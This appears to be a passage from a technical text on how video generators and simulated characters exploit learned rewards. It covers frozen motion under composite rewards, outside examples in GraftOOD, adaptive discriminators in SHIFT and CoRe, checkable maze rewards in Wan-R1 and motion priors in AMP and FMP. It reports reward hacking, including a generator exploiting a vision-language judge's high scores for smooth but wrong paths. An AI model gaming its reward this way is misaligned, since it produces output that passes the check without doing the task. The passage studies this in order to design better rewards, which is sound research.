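When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a video editor called UniVideo on the composite reward, movement fell by 28% overall and by 61% in the videos that originally had real movement. A standard measure of how well the videos matched their text improved during the same training, so a team that tracked only that measure and the reward would have thought the training was working. With the new reward, movement in the videos that originally had real movement changed by 1%.

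The 61% figure is based on very few videos. The new reward preserved more movement than the composite in all of them, and the reported p-value of 0.016 is what six wins out of six would give.

The composite's effect also depended on the generator. On CogVideoX-2b, the composite increased movement by 19%, while VideoScore reduced movement by 42% and a reward based on estimated pixel movement reduced it by 88%. Choosing the best of several ordinary outputs caused no comparable loss of movement, probably because none of the candidates was close to frozen. A held-frame test, like other searches for errors, can't show whether training will exploit the errors it finds.

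In *GraftOOD*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) found a more severe collapse in a text-to-video generator. They trained Wan2.1-1.3B with HPSv3, a reward model for still images, using the average score of each video's highest-scoring 30% of frames as the reward. They measured movement with Dynamic Degree, roughly the percentage of videos in which a program detects substantial motion. The table compares three training algorithms.

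| Training algorithm | HPSv3 reward | Motion-quality score | Dynamic Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting generator) | 4.70 | −0.34 | 48.6 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | −0.43 | 28.7 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 0.21 | 14.2 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 0.47 | 4.9 |

The more an algorithm raised the reward, the less the videos moved. The motion-quality score was highest when movement had almost disappeared. This score comes from the same published work as the one that failed the held-frame test. When Fu and colleagues used the motion-quality score as the training reward, the score rose and movement fell again. Adding a separate pixel-movement reward to HPSv3 slowed the loss of movement but did not prevent it.

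However, a higher Dynamic Degree does not always mean better movement. The score depends on how far pixels move between frames, so a body that melts out of shape can score as high as one that runs. A variant of the method that Fu and colleagues tested scored 58.3, well above the starting generator, but the basketball players in one of its videos were deformed. A large fall in Dynamic Degree is a useful warning, but someone has to watch the videos to tell whether a rise is an improvement.

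### Outside examples

Fu and colleagues' method, GraftOOD, adds videos from other generators, such as Kling and Seedance, to the training. The generator being trained normally makes eight videos for each prompt, and the algorithm compares their rewards. For one prompt in six, GraftOOD replaces four of the eight with outside videos, which the generator learns to reproduce directly. The reward model does not score the outside videos during training, so it can't give them low scores for having too much motion.

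Dynamic Degree rose from 4.9 to 44.4, even though only about 8% of the training videos came from outside. The HPSv3 reward fell from 8.10 to 7.32, still well above its starting value of 4.70. Using outside videos for half the prompts raised Dynamic Degree to 48.7, the level of the starting generator, but lowered the reward to 6.68. The score from VisionReward, an evaluator not used in training, also fell, from 5.08 to 3.97.

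Like the expert demonstrations in the Atari experiments, outside examples can introduce good behaviour that the reward model underrates. But the reward still favours stillness on all the other videos, so engineers have to balance the examples against the reward. They also have to choose the examples well. Fu and colleagues selected some of theirs by HPSv3 score and acknowledge that this selection inherits the reward's limited sensitivity to motion.

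Imitating good videos doesn't always preserve movement, either. In *SHIFT*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a generator that animates a still picture, using real videos and no reward model. Dynamic Degree, a measure of movement, fell from 67% to 33%. They note that the usual training objective gives the generator no explicit incentive to maintain the amount of movement. A team that relies on examples therefore still needs to measure movement.

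### Reward models that change with the generator

SHIFT restores movement with two reward networks that learn to tell real videos from generated ones. One measures pixel movement between neighbouring frames, and the other tracks points across the whole clip. Both networks keep learning from the generator's latest videos as it trains. Unlike online labelling, which also keeps a reward model up to date, SHIFT needs no human judgements because it treats every real video as good and every generated one as bad.

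Ye and colleagues tested the effect of this updating. With both rewards, updating raised the measured amount of movement from 4.14 to 4.35, close to the original generator's 4.39, and improved the appearance score from 82.5 to 83.6. A broader motion score that includes smoothness fell from 89.3 to 87.0. With only the short-range reward, updating slightly improved appearance and left the amount of movement unchanged. Updating seems mainly to limit damage elsewhere in the video while the rewards encourage movement.

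In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) show that updating the reward model can fail when the rest of the training is badly designed. Their reward model scores a video in the generator's compressed internal format, without producing the full images. When they froze the reward model, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps while Dynamic Degree fell from 68.1 to 27.8. When they updated it but trained the generator towards a fixed high score, Dynamic Degree rose to between 84 and 90, then fell to between 17 and 19.

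The fixed target of 0.9 was part of the problem. The updated reward model gave real and generated videos almost the same score, about 0.55, so the generator could never reach the target and the reward kept changing the generator at every step. In CoRe, the method Su and colleagues developed, a generated video only has to score as high as a real video for the same prompt. The generator met this target on 44% of steps, and on those steps the reward had no effect.

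CoRe fits its reward model to two kinds of comparison:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(\text{good real}) - \hat r(\text{generated})\big) - \tfrac12\log\sigma\big(\hat r(\text{good real}) - \hat r(\text{poor real})\big).$$

Both terms are Bradley–Terry losses. With the first term alone, the model could learn to recognise harmless traces of the generator and ignore quality. The second term trains it to rank good real videos above poor ones, such as those with unstable motion. CoRe also keeps the generated videos' internal features close to those of the matching real videos.

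Changing the target kept Dynamic Degree at about 69, and matching the features raised it by another 12 to 15 points. The final values in the paper's tables are between 82 and 87. Image quality fell from 67.9 to between 61 and 64. The generator got some of its movement by copying the camera and object motion of the matching real videos.

In both SHIFT and CoRe, the reward model learns to score an exploit lower once the generator starts producing it. But it also learns to score good generated videos lower, because the training data label every generated video as worse than the real one. CoRe's generator gets no extra reward for making a video that is better than the real one.

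### Rewards that a program can check

A program can sometimes check the movement directly. In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to solve mazes by producing a video of a ball travelling from the start to the goal. A program tracks the ball and compares its route with the best path. The reward is

$$r = 0.3\,(\text{whole path correct}) + 0.5\,(\text{share correct before the first error}) + 0.2\,(\text{maze unchanged}).$$

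If the ball gets the first six of ten steps right before taking a wrong turn, and 95% of the background stays the same, the reward is 0 + 0.30 + 0.19 = 0.49. Credit for partial progress helps at the start of training, when few videos solve a whole maze. The background term discourages the generator from erasing a wall to clear the way.

Before this training, a version fine-tuned on example solutions followed the best path exactly in 33.3% of regular mazes. Training on the checkable reward raised this to 61.1%, while training on rewards from Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, lowered it to 11.1%. The video generator exploited Qwen2.5-VL's high scores for balls that moved smoothly and purposefully along wrong paths. Qwen2.5-VL also gave a perfect score to a video with visible glitches.

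The checkable reward also had weaknesses. On irregular mazes, exact solutions fell from 56.9% to 47.9%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they rose from 4.2% to 30.6%, but the measure of how well the maze stayed unchanged fell from 94.1% to 73.0%. Under the formula, that fall lowers the reward by about 0.04, while the additional exact solutions raise it by about 0.08, so the generator could increase its total reward even as the puzzle became less stable.

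A program can also rank valid behaviour too low. In regular mazes, 75.0% of the videos reached the goal, but only 61.1% followed the best path. A ball that takes a valid detour gets path credit only until it leaves the best path. This scoring is reasonable if the aim is to find the shortest path, but it would be a poor design for a task with several good solutions. Most requests, such as a video of a galloping horse, have no single correct path for a program to check.

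### Recorded motion as a reward

A physically simulated character has weight, joints and contact with the ground, and its policy controls the joints. A task reward can measure whether the character moves in the right direction at the right speed, but not whether it moves naturally. MotionCritic learned to score naturalness from human judgements. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced *adversarial motion priors*, which use recordings of people and animals instead.

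A network called a *discriminator* receives two successive moments of a movement. It learns to output D = 1 for recorded movement and D = −1 for movement that the policy produced. The policy's style reward is

$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\big[0,\ 1-\tfrac14(D-1)^2\big].$$

The policy receives a higher reward when the discriminator misclassifies its movement as recorded motion. Both networks train together, so the discriminator keeps learning from the policy's latest movements.

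The formula has a consequence for new behaviour. Suppose a particular movement has frequency p_rec in the recordings and p_pol in the policy's output. An ideal discriminator chooses D to minimise

$$p_{\text{rec}}(D-1)^2 + p_{\text{pol}}(D+1)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best D, and substituting it into the reward gives

$$D = \frac{p_{\text{rec}}-p_{\text{pol}}}{p_{\text{rec}}+p_{\text{pol}}}, \qquad r_{\text{style}} = 1-\left(\frac{p_{\text{pol}}}{p_{\text{rec}}+p_{\text{pol}}}\right)^2.$$

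A movement that is equally common in the recordings and in the policy's output earns a style reward of 0.75. If the policy produces it twice as often as the recordings do, it earns 0.56. If the recordings never contain it, p_rec is zero, D is −1 and the reward is 0. A graceful cartwheel and a clumsy stumble therefore both earn nothing if neither appears in the recordings. The style reward measures resemblance to the recordings, so it ranks good new movement too low by design.

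A real discriminator is less strict because it is a smooth network, so a movement close to a recorded one can earn part of the reward. It also compares moments only a thirtieth of a second apart, so a new sequence can score well if its short pieces resemble the recordings. Peng and colleagues trained a character on separate clips of walking and punching, and it learned to walk up to a target and punch it. Another character, trained on clips of people getting up from the ground, learned to tuck into a roll when it fell forwards, although no clip showed this.

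Characters learn new combinations of movements more easily than new kinds of movement. A character trained only on recordings of walking never learned to run, even when the task required speeds of up to 5 metres per second. It scored 0.46 out of 1 on the task, compared with 0.90 for characters that also had clips of jogging and running. A character with only running clips scored 0.63 because it could not match the slower speeds.

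### How far the task reward can help

The policy trains on a weighted sum of the two rewards:

$$r = w_{\text{task}}\,r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{style}}\,r_{\text{style}}.$$

A new movement earns more total reward than a familiar one if its weighted gain in task reward is larger than its weighted loss in style reward. Peng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5. In an invented example, a character has only walking clips and has to move fast. Walking earns 0.4 for the task and 0.75 for style, while running earns 1 for the task and 0 for style. The totals are 0.575 for walking and 0.5 for running, so the character walks.

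Raising the task weight to 0.7 and lowering the style weight to 0.3 changes the totals to 0.505 and 0.7, so running scores higher. But an ungainly hop at the same speed would also earn 0.7, since its task reward is the same and its style reward is also zero. A larger task weight allows new movement, whether good or bad. Adding clips of running avoids this problem, but someone has to know in advance that the character will need to run.

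A policy may not learn a movement even when it has a recording to imitate. Peng and colleagues warn that a policy given a large and varied set of clips tends to imitate only a few of them. Even when the only clip was a front flip, their character tended to shuffle forwards instead, which kept it from falling.

### Freezing the motion prior

An AMP discriminator learns from one policy's output, so engineers have to train a new one for each policy. Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *FMP*, train a motion model once and then freeze it. Their Flow-Matching Motion Prior is a small generative model that learns from fifth-of-a-second pieces of human motion. It produces a reward in four steps:

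1. Take the robot's last fifth of a second of movement, x.
2. Mix it with random noise to get (1 − τ) × noise + τ × x, where τ is between 0 and 1.
3. Have the frozen model remove the noise. The result, x̂, resembles the robot's movement but is closer to the human recordings.
4. Give a reward that shrinks as the gap between x and x̂ grows.

With Cheng and colleagues' settings, the reward is exp(−κe/ē), where e is the mean squared gap, ē is the average gap early in training, and κ sets how quickly the reward falls.

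After that early phase, the score for a movement no longer depends on how often the policy produces it. The same prior can serve several tasks. Engineers can also inspect x̂ to see which movement the reward favours. They can exclude parts of the body from the comparison, which could, for example, leave the arms free to move in new ways while the legs stay close to the recordings. Because the prior exists before the policy does, they could also use it to score recordings of good movements that were left out of its training data, to find which ones it underrates.

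However, as with any frozen reward, the prior's mistakes persist throughout training. If the model leaves an odd movement almost unchanged in step 3, that movement will keep earning a high reward.

New behaviour is still at a disadvantage. If the recordings contain no cartwheels, the model will probably turn a cartwheel into something more familiar, leaving a large gap and a low reward. The reward never reaches zero, and its size depends partly on τ. With τ close to 1, there is almost no noise to remove, so x̂ is nearly identical to x and any movement earns a high reward. With τ close to 0, x̂ depends little on what the robot is doing. Cheng and colleagues used values from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the task.

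They also made the prior depend on the task. In tennis, a well-formed swing at the wrong moment looks natural but misses the ball, so a prior that judges only style would score it too high. The tennis prior therefore also receives the hitting target and the time until contact. With this prior, a single policy learned both forehand and backhand strokes, but it did not learn both with a style-only prior or with the task reward alone. The added information helps the policy choose among recorded strokes at the right time, but a good stroke that nobody recorded would still score low.
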